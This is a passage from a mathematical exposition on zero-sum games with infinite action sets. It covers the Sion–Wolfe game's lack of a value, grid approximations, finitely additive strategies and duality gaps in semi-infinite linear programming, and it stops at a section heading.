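In a guessing game from Ferguson's textbook, which of these theorems applies depends on whether the winning inequality is strict. Both players choose numbers in [0, 1], and Player I wins 1 if the numbers are at least 1/3 apart and 0 otherwise. The pairs at which Player I wins form a closed set, so the payoff is upper semicontinuous and Player I is guaranteed an optimal strategy. If the numbers must instead be more than 1/3 apart, the pairs at which Player I does not win form a closed set, so the payoff is lower semicontinuous and Player II is guaranteed an optimal strategy.

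Both players have optimal strategies under either rule. If Player I chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, no y is within 1/3 of both, so Player I wins with probability at least 1/2. If Player II chooses 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, every x is less than 1/3 away from at least one, so Player I wins with probability at most 1/2. The semicontinuity theorems guarantee an optimal strategy for one player but don't settle whether the other has one.

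The boundary case can also change the value, as it does when the threshold is 1/2 instead of 1/3. If Player I wins only at distances greater than 1/2, Player II can name 1/2 and never lose, so the value is 0. If a distance of exactly 1/2 also wins, Player I can again win at least half the time by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player II can prevent Player I from winning more often than that by choosing 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, so the value is 1/2. The two payoff functions differ only where |x − y| = 1/2, a set of area 0 in the square.

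### The Sion–Wolfe game

When the payoff jumps in both directions, compact action sets no longer guarantee that the game has a value. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, recall that Ville already had an example. In his game, players outbid each other with numbers from the unit interval, and a modified payoff makes the highest bid a bad choice. This is similar to the larger-number game, except that the numbers approach 1 instead of growing without limit.

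Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a less contrived example in 1957, in *On a Game Without a Value*. Both players choose numbers in [0, 1], and the payoff to Player I is

A(x, y) = −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,

A(x, y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,

A(x, y) = +1 otherwise.

Player II wins in the diagonal band of the unit square between the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2, Player I wins on both sides of the band, and the players tie on the lines.

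The game is a Colonel Blotto game, in which commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force takes each one. Here there are two battlefields, an open field and a fort. Each player has one unit of troops, and Player II has an extra half unit already stationed at the fort. Player I sends x to the field and 1 − x to the fort, while Player II sends y and 1 − y. Player I takes the field if x > y, and takes the fort if 1 − x > (1 − y) + 1/2, that is, if y > x + 1/2. Player I can never take both. The payoff to Player I is +1 for taking one, −1 for losing both, and 0 for losing one and tying at the other.

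Aspect and Ewerhart (2022), in *Colonel Blotto games with a head start*, say that such contests arise in marketing, elections and war. In the finite versions they solve, the players tend to commit troops in amounts close to multiples of the head start, and the favourite tries to guess how many troops the underdog sends to the field where neither has an advantage.

Multiples of the head start also appear in the infinite game. Suppose Player I chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each:

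| Player II's action | Payoff at x = 0 | Payoff at x = 1/2 | Payoff at x = 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2/3 |
| 0 < y < 1/2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 < y < 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Player I therefore guarantees 1/3. Now suppose Player II chooses 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7:

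| Player I's action | Payoff at y = 1/4 | Payoff at y = 1/2 | Payoff at y = 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 3/7 |
| 0 < x < 1/4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1/7 |
| x = 1/4 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 2/7 |
| 1/4 < x < 1/2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 3/7 |
| x = 1/2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 1/2 < x < 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1/7 |
| x = 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 3/7 |

Player II caps the payoff at 3/7.

### Why neither player can do better

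In a finite game, a difference between 1/3 and 3/7 would mean that at least one player had a better strategy, but in this game neither player does.

**Player I cannot guarantee more than 1/3.** Let p be any mixed strategy, and let P be the probability it assigns to [0, 1/2).

- If P ≤ 1/3, Player II names 1. Player I then wins only with numbers below 1/2, so the expected payoff is at most P, and hence at most 1/3.
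- If P > 1/3, Player II names a number y just below 1/2. Player I loses with every number below y and wins with every number above it. As y rises towards 1/2, the probability that p gives to the numbers from y up to 1/2 tends to 0, so the expected payoff tends to (1 − P) − P = 1 − 2P, which is less than 1/3. Some y below 1/2 therefore holds Player I to less than 1/3.

**Player II cannot cap the payoff below 3/7.** Let q be any mixed strategy for Player II, giving probability a to the number 1 and probability b to the interval [0, 1/2).

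- If a ≤ 4/7, Player I names 1. This ties against 1 and beats everything else, so the expected payoff is 1 − a ≥ 3/7.
- If a > 4/7 and b ≤ 1/7, Player I names 0. This beats every number above 1/2 and loses only to numbers strictly between 0 and 1/2, so the expected payoff is at least a − b > 3/7.
- If a > 4/7 and b > 1/7, Player I names a number x just below 1/2. As x rises towards 1/2, Player I comes to beat all of [0, 1/2) and the number 1, and to lose to all of [1/2, 1), apart from a probability that tends to 0. The expected payoff tends to (a + b) − (1 − a − b) = 2(a + b) − 1, which is greater than 2(5/7) − 1 = 3/7.

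So the lower value is 1/3, the upper value is 3/7, and the gap is

3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21 ≈ 0.095.

Both players nevertheless have security strategies, and each has more than one. Player I can also choose 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, and Player II can replace 1/4 by any other number strictly between 0 and 1/2. Against Player II's strategy in the table, mixing 0, 1/2 and 1 equally earns Player I 1/3, while mixing only 0 and 1 as above earns 3/7. In a game with a value, every pair of security strategies would have the same expected payoff.

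The exploitability of a pair of strategies is never less than the gap, so one of the players can always gain at least 1/21 by changing strategy alone. If Player I chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 and Player II keeps to the strategy in the table, the expected payoff is 8/21 and each player could gain exactly 1/21, so this pair reaches the bound. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a general theorem by Tijs from 1977 that a zero-sum game has a value if and only if, for every ε > 0, it has a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

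### Where the limit loses payoff

The game must contain the pattern in Hanneke's theorem, and the proofs above show where. If both players choose numbers below 1/2, y is always less than x + 1/2, so the larger number wins. This part of the game is a larger-number game whose numbers approach 1/2, and each player wants a number just below 1/2 but above the opponent's.

For any finite set F of Player II's actions, Player I can pick a number z below 1/2 but above every member of F that is below 1/2. Choosing 0, z and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 then gives an expected payoff of at least 3/7 against every action in F. The payoff falls below 3/7 only against z itself, where it is 2/7, and against numbers strictly between z and 1/2, where it is 1/7. As F grows to include numbers ever closer to 1/2, z must also approach 1/2. Unlike the set of positive integers, [0, 1] contains the limit,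 so the strategies converge to one that chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities. But this limit strategy earns only 2/7 against y = 1, because 1/2 only ties with 1, while every z below 1/2 wins against it.

Upper semicontinuity in x therefore fails at the pair (1/2, 1), and the sets K(F) for w = 3/7 have no common member. Changing the payoff at this pair alone from 0 to +1 closes the gap. Player I can then guarantee 1/2 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and Player II can hold the payoff to at most 1/2 by choosing 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The altered game has value 1/2, which lies above the original interval from 1/3 to 3/7.

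Changing the payoff along both lines makes the whole function semicontinuous, so Glicksberg's theorem then gives a value. However, the value depends heavily on the choice:

| Payoff where y = x or y = x + 1/2 | Semicontinuity | Value | Optimal strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Upper | 1 | Player I names 1; any strategy for Player II |
| 0 | Neither | None; lower value 1/3, upper value 3/7 | None |
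| −1 | Lower | 0 | Player I mixes 0 and 1 equally; Player II mixes 1/2 and 1 equally |

Changing the rule for ties moves the result across half the range of possible payoffs. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, also restore an equilibrium by slightly altering the game. They connect it with several other games that lack equilibria and attribute the lack of equilibrium in all of them to "hiding spots", which violate the payoff-security conditions known to be sufficient for an equilibrium. Parthasarathy's remedy leaves the payoff unchanged but requires one player to use a strategy with a probability density.

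### Finite grids

People often solve a game on an interval by replacing the interval with a fine grid. Aspect and Ewerhart tried this on the Sion–Wolfe game, letting both players choose only multiples of 1/n. When n is odd, no two multiples are exactly 1/2 apart, so the grid contains no points on the tie line y = x + 1/2. For odd n, they therefore solved the game with the original payoff and with three adjusted payoffs that restore the line.

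| Grid | Payoff used on the grid | Value for every such n ≥ 4 | Position relative to 1/3 and 3/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n even | Original | 2/5 | Between them |
| n odd | Original | 3/7 | At the upper value |
| n odd | Ties at the grid distances just below and just above 1/2 | 2/5 | Between them |
| n odd | Tie line moved up by 1/(2n) | 1/3 | At the lower value |
| n odd | Tie line moved down by 1/(2n) | 1/2 | Above the upper value |

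With the original payoff, the value alternates between 2/5 and 3/7 each time n increases by 1, so it does not converge. On the even grids it is always 2/5, so a numerical study that used only those grids would appear to show convergence to 0.4, even though the infinite game has no value.

On an even grid, the last point below 1/2 is z = 1/2 − 1/n. Player I's only optimal strategy is to choose 0, z and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and Player II's is to choose z, 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities. In the full game, the players can also choose numbers between z and 1/2. Player II can use one against Player I's strategy to lower the expected payoff from 2/5 to 1/5, and Player I can use one against Player II's strategy to raise it from 2/5 to 3/5. A finer grid moves z closer to 1/2 but does not reduce these losses. In Ville's proof, by contrast, continuity limits the gain from leaving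 the grid to 1/n.

The strategies remain exploitable in the limit. Player I's strategies converge to a mixture of 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, whose guarantee is 1/5. Player II's strategies converge to a mixture of 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, whose cap is 3/5. The exploitability of this pair is 2/5, more than four times the minimum of 2/21.

The results become easier to interpret if only one player is confined to the grid. The game is then semi-finite and has a value. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* gives the values for even n:

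| Who must use the grid | Value |
|---|---|
| Player I only | 1/3 |
| Both players | 2/5 |
| Player II only | 3/7 |

Restricting Player I alone to the grid cannot give a value above the lower value of the full game, and here it gives exactly 1/3 because a security strategy for Player I is on the grid. Likewise, restricting Player II alone gives the upper value because a security strategy for Player II is on the grid. Restricting Player II as well as Player I raises the value by 1/15, since Player II can no longer choose a point between z and 1/2. Letting Player I use the whole interval again raises it by a further 1/35. These two increases add up to the gap. If the payoff were continuous, both would tend to 0 as the grid became finer.

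The value of 1/2 in the last row of the grid results comes instead from the adjusted payoff. Aspect and Ewerhart replace the number 1/2 in the definition of the game with a parameter α and solve the infinite game for other values of α. The game has value 1/3 if α is between 1/2 and 1, and value 1/2 if α is between 1/3 and 1/2. Within this range, only α = 1/2 produces a gap. Moving the tie line by 1/(2n) to fit an odd grid therefore replaces the game with a neighbouring one that has a value, and the grid gives that game's value correctly. However small the shift, its direction determines whether that value is 1/3 or 1/2.

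Von Neumann's theorem gives every finite game a value, whatever its payoffs, so a value for every grid is no evidence that the infinite game has one. To draw a conclusion about the infinite game, we have to compute the guarantee g(pₙ) and the cap c(qₙ) of the grid strategies pₙ and qₙ against all actions in [0, 1]. If the difference c(qₙ) − g(pₙ) tends to 0, the game has a value and both sequences approach optimality. On the even grids of the Sion–Wolfe game, this difference is 2/5 for every n.

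*Strategic Approximations of Discontinuous Games* gives conditions under which a discontinuous game has a countable set of pure strategies that makes finite approximation reliable. If a sequence of finite games eventually includes each strategy in the set, every limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of the infinite game. The Sion–Wolfe game cannot have such a set. The finite games would all have equilibria, and by compactness some subsequence of these would converge to a pair of mixed strategies on [0, 1]. If such a set existed, that pair would be an equilibrium of the infinite game, which has none.

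## Which mixed strategies are allowed and when expected payoffs exist

The Sion–Wolfe game has no value if the players may use any countably additive distribution on [0, 1]. It has one if we change which mixed strategies are allowed, and different choices give different values. A game's value therefore depends on both the payoff function and the class of mixed strategies each player may use. The smallest commonly used class consists of finite-support strategies. Countable-support strategies can spread probability over an infinite list of actions. Countably additive distributions also include those with a density, such as the uniform distribution on an interval. Finitely additive distributions form the largest class, and one defined on the integers can give each integer probability zero.

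### From finite mixtures to densities

If payoffs lie between −M and M, finite-support and countable-support strategies give the same lower and upper values. For any ε > 0, a countable-support strategy puts all but at most ε of its probability on some finite set of actions. Moving the remaining probability onto one of those actions changes the expected payoff against each y, and therefore the guarantee, by at most 2Mε.

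Allowing infinite mixtures may provide an optimal strategy where finite mixtures have none. Suppose both players name positive integers. Player I receives 1 if the numbers match and always pays a fee of 1/2ʸ, where y is Player II's number. If Player I names y with probability p(y), the expected payoff against y is p(y) − 1/2ʸ. To avoid a loss against every y, Player I must name each n with probability exactly 1/2ⁿ, because the probabilities sum to 1. This guarantees 0. Player II can hold the payoff to at most 1/N, for any N, by choosing uniformly from 1 to N, so the value is 0. Finite mixtures can guarantee payoffs arbitrarily close to 0, but none is optimal because each loses against every number it leaves out.

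With unbounded payoffs, the two classes can give different values. In the matching game with a prize of 2ⁿ for a match on n, the value is 1 if countable support is allowed. With finite support, Player I can guarantee only 0, because Player II can name a number outside Player I's support. Player II still cannot hold Player I's expected payoff below 1, so the restriction to finite support creates a gap of 1.

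In Kuhn's game, where Player II chooses a continuous function with average 1/2, countable support is no better for Player I than finite support, because some finite set carries nearly all the probability. To do better, Player I needs a distribution such as the uniform one.

Requiring a mixed strategy to have a density excludes pure strategies and finite mixtures. Parthasarathy showed in 1970 that this restriction can give a value to a game that otherwise lacks one. Suppose the payoff on the unit square is bounded, and continuous except on finitely many curves y = f(x), where each f is continuous. If Player II must use a density and Player I may use any distribution, the game has a value.

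For a fixed density q, as x′ tends to x, A(x′, y) tends to A(x, y) for every y except possibly the finitely many points where the curves pass above x. The density q gives those points probability zero, so A(x, q) is continuous in x. In the game where Player II's actions are the densities, Player I's action set is compact and the payoff is continuous in x. By the case we have already solved, this game has a value and Player I has an optimal strategy. A mixture of finitely many densities is again a density, so the original game has the same value.

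In the Sion–Wolfe game, the discontinuities lie on y = x and y = x + 1/2, so the theorem applies whichever player must use a density:

- If Player II must, Player I can name 1. Player II's number is below 1 with probability 1, so Player I always wins and the value is 1.
- If Player I must, Player II can mix 1/2 and 1 equally. Every x other than 0, 1/2 and 1 wins against one of these numbers and loses to the other, so the cap is 0. Player I guarantees 0 by spreading half the probability evenly over [0, 0.1] and half over [0.9, 1]. The value is 0.

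Either way, requiring one player to use a density closes the gap at a value that is worse for that player and lies outside the original interval from 1/3 to 3/7. The requirement suits a contest in which one player cannot control a choice exactly, but it doesn't show how to play the original game.

### Games with undefined expected payoffs

Ferguson's textbook gives two examples of games with unbounded payoffs. In the simpler one, Player I chooses x = −1 or x = 1, Player II chooses any integer y, and the payoff is xy. With finite-support strategies, the value is 0. It is optimal for Player I to choose −1 and 1 with equal probability and for Player II to choose 0.

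In this game, if Player I plays 1 with probability 0.51, the expected payoff is 0.02y, which Player II can make arbitrarily negative. Every strategy except the equal mixture has a guarantee of −∞, so Player I's only ε-optimal strategy is the optimal one.

Now suppose Player II names 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ each, for k = 1, 2, 3, …. Against x = 1, each positive number contributes 1/2 to the expected payoff and each negative number contributes −1/2. The gains and losses each sum to infinity, so the expected payoff is undefined. If we allow this strategy, the expected payoff of even Player I's optimal mixture against it is undefined.

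Ferguson's other game is symmetric. Player I names i and Player II names j, both from 0, 1, 2, …, and the payoff is

A(i, j) = 4ʲ if i > j, 0 if i = j, and −4ⁱ if i < j.

The larger number wins an amount that depends on the smaller one. Let p give 0, 1, 2, … the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so that i has probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. Against a fixed j, Player I wins 4ʲ with probability 1/2ʲ⁺¹, which contributes 2ʲ/2. The losses to j contribute

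−(1/2)(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ʲ⁻¹) = −(2ʲ − 1)/2.

The total is 1/2 for every j, so g(p) = 1/2. By symmetry, if Player II uses the same distribution, Player II earns 1/2 against every i, so the cap on Player I's payoff is −1/2. Each player therefore appears to guarantee a gain of 1/2 at the other's expense.

This seems to contradict the inequality g(p) ≤ A(p, q) ≤ c(q), but the proof of that inequality assumed that A(p, q) exists. Here it doesn't. For each j, the pairs with i > j contribute

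4ʲ × (1/2ʲ⁺¹) × (1/2ʲ⁺¹) = 1/4,

so the gains add up to infinity, and by symmetry the losses do too. If we sum over i first and then over j, we get 1/2. If we sum over j first, we get −1/2. Summing over larger and larger squares, with i and j both at most N, gives 0.

Player I can do even better by naming only odd numbers, choosing 2k + 1 with probability 3/4ᵏ⁺¹ for k = 0, 1, 2, …. This strategy gives an expected payoff of exactly 1 against every j. No strategy guarantees more, because no payoff against j = 0 exceeds 1. A formal calculation that allows every distribution therefore gives a lower value of 1 and an upper value of −1.

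### Ways to restore the inequality

This reversal can't happen if payoffs are bounded above or below, because either the gains or the losses then have a finite total and the order of summation doesn't matter. The expected payoff may still be infinite. For example, suppose Players I and II choose non-negative numbers x and y, and the payoff is (x − y)². Player I can guarantee an expected payoff of at least n² by mixing 0 and 2n equally, but no finite mixture guarantees an infinite one. Drawing x from the density 2/(π(1 + x²)) does guarantee an infinite expected payoff, as Feinberg and colleagues show for a class of games that includes this one.

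Allowing only finite-support strategies also restores the inequality, but the game may still have no value. In the 4ʲ game, Player II can answer any finite-support strategy with a number larger than every number in its support, and Player I then always loses at least 1. Player I can guarantee a payoff of −1 by naming 0, so the lower value is −1. By symmetry, the upper value is 1.

Feinberg and colleagues use a less restrictive class of strategies. They call a strategy safe if its expected payoff exists against every strategy of the opponent, and they define the lower and upper values using only safe strategies. In the games they study, the payoff is bounded below for each fixed x and bounded above for each fixed y, so every finite-support strategy is safe.

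| Strategies allowed in the 4ʲ game | Player I's best guarantee | Player II's lowest cap |
|---|---|---|
| Finite support | −1 | 1 |
| Safe | −1 | 1 |
| All countably additive | 1 | −1 |

Safe strategies do no better than finite mixtures here. If 4ⁱ has a finite average under a safe strategy, the payoff against j tends to minus that average as j grows, and this limit is at most −1. If the average is infinite, the guarantee is −∞. Feinberg and colleagues said it was unknown whether, under their basic assumptions, the best guarantee over all strategies could exceed the lowest cap over all strategies. It does in Ferguson's game, which satisfies those assumptions.

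They then look for conditions under which unsafe strategies are no temptation. Let m(x) be the infimum of A(x, y) over y, the worst that can happen to Player I after choosing x. Their condition for Player I requires an action y₀ of Player II and numbers γ between 0 and 1 and L > 0 such that

min{A(x, y₀), 0} ≤ γm(x) + L for every x.

The condition requires that if an action exposes Player I to a very large loss against some reply, Player I also loses a comparable amount by playing it against y₀. If p has a finite guarantee, its expected payoff against y₀ is not −∞, so by the condition the average of m(x) under p is not −∞ either. Player I's expected losses are therefore finite against every q, so p is safe. In the 4ʲ game, playing i exposes Player I to a loss of 4ⁱ, but Player I wins against any fixed j once i is large enough, so no y₀ satisfies the condition.

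The game has a value and both players have safe optimal strategies if this condition and its mirror image hold, the payoff is semicontinuous in the favourable direction for each player, and distant actions are bad enough for the player choosing them, meaning that A(x₀, y) is inf-compact in y for some x₀ and −A(x, y₁) is inf-compact in x for some y₁. Neither action set needs to be compact. The revised paper, *Solutions for Zero-Sum Two-Player Games with Noncompact Decision Sets and Unbounded Payoffs* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2017), also needs no convexity condition on the payoffs.

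In one example, two teams are each due to finish their part of a project on a target date. A team that finishes t days early or late pays the other t². If Player I's error is x and Player II's is y, the payoff to Player I is y² − x², and both teams should finish on time. The expected payoff is undefined if both errors have infinite variance, but Player I has no reason to use an infinite-variance strategy because it guarantees only −∞.

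Heavy penalties for distant actions do not ensure that expected payoffs exist unless the condition on losses also holds. In another of their examples, both players name positive integers, and Player I receives 4ˣ6ʸ if x < y and pays 6ˣ4ʸ if x > y. If Player I names each x with probability 11/12ˣ, the expected payoff against y is (11/2)6ʸ − (55/2)2ʸ. This is never below −22, so the strategy has a finite guarantee, but its expected payoff is undefined if Player II names each y with probability 1/2ʸ.

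### Finitely additive strategies

If we drop countable additivity, the order of averaging can matter even when payoffs are bounded. A finitely additive probability satisfies P(B ∪ C) = P(B) + P(C) for disjoint sets B and C. This rule extends to any finite number of disjoint sets but may fail for infinitely many. For example, one such probability assigns 0 to every finite set of positive integers and 1 to every set with a finite complement, so a number chosen this way exceeds any number named in advance with probability 1. Milchtaich, in *Best-Response Equilibrium*, uses similar strategies on the real line and notes that any finitely additive probability extends to all subsets, though generally in more than one way. The values in the example above, for instance, do not determine the probability that the number is odd.

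If both players use such a strategy in the larger-number game, the expected payoff depends on whose number we average over first. For any fixed y, Player I's number x is larger with probability 1, so averaging over x and then over y gives +1. Averaging over y first gives −1, because for any fixed x, Player II's number is larger with probability 1.

Every game with bounded payoffs has a value if we allow finitely additive strategies and fix the order of averaging. *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2025) explains that the finitely additive probabilities on all subsets of a set form a compact space on which the average of every bounded function is continuous. This repairs the step in the semi-finite proof that fails when Player I has infinitely many actions. The sets K(F) now have a common member p*, which earns at least the upper value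 for finite-support strategies against every y. If we always average over x first, p* also earns at least this much against every finitely additive q, and Player II can hold Player I arbitrarily close to this amount with a finite mixture. The value is therefore the upper value of the finite-support game. If we always average over y first, the value is the lower value of that game.

Yanovskaya's *The solution of the infinite zero-sum two-person games infinite-additive strategies* (1970) defined payoffs for pairs of finitely additive strategies and proved that every game with bounded payoffs then has a value. In 1972, David Heath and William Sudderth derived a generalisation of von Neumann's theorem from Bruno de Finetti's result that posted betting odds either agree with a finitely additive probability or allow someone to win for certain. Similarly, in a game, for any number w, either Player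 II has a finite mixture that caps Player I's expected payoff at some number below w, or Player I has a finitely additive strategy that earns at least w against every action. The order of integration doesn't matter here, because only one player at a time uses an infinite mixture.

Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out in 1996 that the player with the inner integral has the advantage, and proposed a weighted average of the payoffs from the two orders of integration. With equal weights, the larger-number game has value 0, as expected from its symmetry.

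The Sion–Wolfe game shows how much depends on this choice. The players may now choose a number "just below 1/2", meaning a strategy that gives probability 1 to every interval from 1/2 − ε up to but not including 1/2. If both do so, the payoff depends on whose number is larger, and the strategies leave this open. Let t be the payoff we assign to this case, anywhere from −1 to +1. Player I's optimal strategy is then to choose 0, just below 1/2, and 1 with probabilities in the ratio (1 + t) : 1 : (3 + t). Player II's is to choose 1/2, just below 1/2, and 1 in the same ratio. The value is

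(2 + t)/(5 + 2t).

| Strategies allowed in the Sion–Wolfe game | Value |
|---|---|
| Countably additive | None; lower value 1/3, upper value 3/7 |
| Player I must use a density | 0 |
| Player II must use a density | 1 |
| Finitely additive, averaging over y first (t = −1) | 1/3 |
| Finitely additive, averaging over x first (t = 1) | 3/7 |
| Finitely additive, equal weights (t = 0) | 2/5 |
| Yanovskaya's solution (t = √2 − 1) | √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 |

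The last row comes from the pair of strategies that Milchtaich attributes to Yanovskaya. That pair is optimal only if t equals the value of the game. The equal-weights value is 2/5, as on the even grids, where the players tie if both choose the last grid point below 1/2.

### Equilibria without a fixed order

In 2005, Maxwell Stinchcombe let an integral have a set of possible values and then selected from the set in a way that respects each player's best replies. Khan and colleagues, who include Stinchcombe, now call this awkward and avoid it. To prove that every game with bounded payoffs has a finitely additive equilibrium, they take equilibria of larger and larger finite versions of the game and pass to a limit of the joint distributions over all the players' actions. The limit gives a probability to every set of action pairs, such as the set where x > y, so they don't need to choose an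 order of integration.

But the limit can depend on which finite versions are used. In the larger-number game, if both players may name numbers up to n, they tie, so the limiting payoff is 0. If Player I may name numbers up to n + 1 and Player II only up to n, Player I wins by naming n + 1, so the limiting payoff is +1. Both limits are equilibria under this definition, since a player who switches to any particular integer loses to an opponent whose number exceeds every integer. The existence theorem therefore does not determine a unique payoff for this game.

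In Milchtaich's best-response equilibrium, each player evaluates single actions against the opponent's strategy, which avoids averaging over both strategies. For every number a below the supremum of A(x, q) over x, Player I's strategy p must give probability zero to the set of actions x with A(x, q) < a. (If p does not define a probability for that set, the set must be contained in sets of arbitrarily small probability.) The condition for Player II is the mirror image.

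For the Sion–Wolfe game, Milchtaich lets Player I mix 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and Player II mix "just below 1/2" and 1 with the same probabilities. This pair is a best-response equilibrium with payoff 1/3. Another best-response equilibrium has payoff 3/7. In it, Player I chooses 0, just below 1/2, and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, and Player II uses the security strategy that mixes 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Best-response equilibria can therefore have different payoffs, unlike equilibria in an ordinary zero-sum game, so the payoff of 1/3 cannot take the place of a value.

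Both players may even expect to lose. In Ville's bidding game, both can choose just below 1, and every action then earns its player −1 against the other's strategy. Since all actions are equally good, the pair of strategies is a best-response equilibrium, although the players cannot both lose in a zero-sum game. Milchtaich explains that a player expects −1 from a known action, but the expected payoff to the pair of strategies does not exist.

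Unlike the equilibria of Khan and colleagues, a best-response equilibrium may not exist. Milchtaich gives a two-player example with unbounded payoffs and leaves open whether there is one with bounded payoffs. The "legitimate equilibrium" that Flesch and colleagues proposed in 2021 exists for all bounded payoffs, because players value their current strategy optimistically and the alternatives pessimistically. This definition can be too lenient. Suppose a single player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and earns 1 if it is rational and 0 otherwise, and that strategies assign probabilities only to finite unions of intervals. Milchtaich shows that choosing uniformly is then a legitimate equilibrium, even though the usual extension of this strategy to a countably additive distribution picks an irrational number with probability 1.

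### Whether to treat these distributions as strategies

Khan and colleagues argue that finite additivity is the better choice for games with infinite action sets, because it makes the set of mixed strategies compact and removes the need to decide which sets have probabilities. De Finetti and Leonard Savage had argued that a person's degrees of belief should extend to every set of possibilities, which countable additivity often prevents. Finitely additive strategies also describe limits that players have good reason to approach. In an example from Milchtaich, a buyer makes an offer to a seller who will accept any positive price. Every positive offer is higher than necessary, so the best reply is an offer "just above zero".

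The objection is that nobody can make that offer, because a buyer has to name a price and no random device can produce a positive integer while giving every integer probability zero. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that such strategies in effect add new points to the action set, but reply that we should treat those points as part of the model from the start. Milchtaich treats mixed strategies as an outside observer's description of what a player will do, and does not require them to be playable.

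Using a finitely additive strategy as an idealisation is harmless when the guarantees of playable strategies approach its own. In the one-player game with payoff 1 − 1/n, naming larger and larger integers gives guarantees that rise to 1, and a finitely additive strategy that attains 1 is shorthand for that sequence. In the larger-number game, the finitely additive limit earns +1 against every integer, but every playable strategy guarantees only −1, so Player I cannot approach a guarantee of +1.

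One of Mertens's reasons for requiring ε-optimal strategies with finite support is practical, since a player can generate only discrete random choices in finite time. To choose among a list of actions with given probabilities, a player can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of those lengths. The player then tosses a fair coin to generate the binary digits of a number in the interval, stopping once the digits show which piece contains it. A coin with an unknown bias also works if the player groups the tosses in pairs, counts heads–tails as 1 and tails–heads as 0, and ignores the other pairs.

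Mertens gives more weight to safety. Suppose Player I applies a one-sided minimax theorem and finds a strategy that "guarantees" +1, while Player II applies the mirror theorem and finds one that "guarantees" at most −1. They cannot both be right about what will happen when they play. Each can rely only on what finite mixtures secure, because those expected payoffs do not depend on a theory of integration or on how the opponent randomises. Mertens argues that when a game has no value in finite-support strategies, the general minimax theorems produce one only by restricting one player or the other to finite mixtures, which makes the number "completely arbitrary and misleading". The values 1/3 and 3/7 for the Sion–Wolfe game arise in this way.

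In Kuhn's game, Mertens's requirement reduces Player I's best guarantee from 1/2 to 0, even though the uniform distribution is countably additive and every expected payoff exists. But Player I needs unlimited precision to guarantee 1/2, because generating the uniform number to any fixed number of binary digits gives a finite mixture, and Player II can then choose a continuous function that is 0 at every number with that many digits.

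## Linear programmes with infinitely many constraints

Mertens's case for finite-support strategies has a counterpart in optimisation. If Player I has m actions, a semi-finite game is a linear programme in which Player I chooses a mixed strategy p and a number v so as to

maximise v subject to p₁A(x₁, y) + … + pₘA(xₘ, y) ≥ v for every y in Y.

It differs from the programme of a finite game only in having one constraint for each of Player II's possibly infinitely many actions. A linear programme with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is called semi-infinite. Player II's programme is to choose a finite-support strategy q and a number w so as to

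minimise w subject to A(xᵢ, q) ≤ w for i = 1, …, m.

This is the finite-support dual of Player I's programme, also called the Haar dual after Alfréd Haar, who studied infinite systems of linear inequalities in 1924. Basu, Martin and Ryan (2015), in *Strong duality and sensitivity analysis in semi-infinite linear programming*, report that later researchers corrected errors in Haar's duality proof and showed how to reformulate a programme to close its duality gap.

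For a general minimisation programme, the finite-support dual puts non-negative weights on finitely many constraints so that their weighted left-hand sides sum to the objective. The weighted sum of the right-hand sides is then a lower bound on the minimum. The best such bound equals the minimum if the programme has finitely many constraints, but may be strictly smaller if it has infinitely many.

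### A programme with a gap

Choose two numbers u and z so as to minimise u subject to

u ≥ −1, and u + z/n ≥ 0 for n = 1, 2, 3, ….

If u were negative, z would have to be at least n times |u| for every n, which is impossible. So u is at least 0, and since u = z = 0 satisfies every constraint, the minimum is 0.

For the dual, let λ₀ be the weight on the first constraint and λₙ the weight on u + z/n ≥ 0. The objective has coefficient 1 on u and 0 on z, so

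λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + … = 1 and λ₁ + λ₂/2 + λ₃/3 + … = 0.

The second equation forces λ₁, λ₂, … all to be 0, because any weight on the later constraints leaves a positive coefficient on z. Therefore λ₀ = 1 and the best bound is −1. The gap is 1, even though both programmes have optimal solutions. Spreading the weight over infinitely many constraints would not close the gap, since the sum in the second equation would still be positive.

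Solving larger and larger finite versions never gives the value of the full programme. If we keep u ≥ −1 and the first N of the other constraints, u = −1 and z = N satisfy them all, so the minimum is −1 for every N.

We can also see the gap by eliminating z. Each constraint u + z/n ≥ 0 only bounds z from below. In a finite system we could discard all such constraints, because a large enough z satisfies them. Here the lower bounds grow without limit when u is negative, so no z satisfies them all. *Projection* (2013) uses this kind of elimination to show that a semi-infinite programme with a finite optimal value can have a dual with a different value, and that an infeasible one can have a dual with a finite value. Neither can happen in a finite programme. A simple example of the second is to minimise u subject to u ≥ 0 and z ≥ n for every positive integer n. No z satisfies these constraints,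 but the dual has value 0.

### A cone that is not closed

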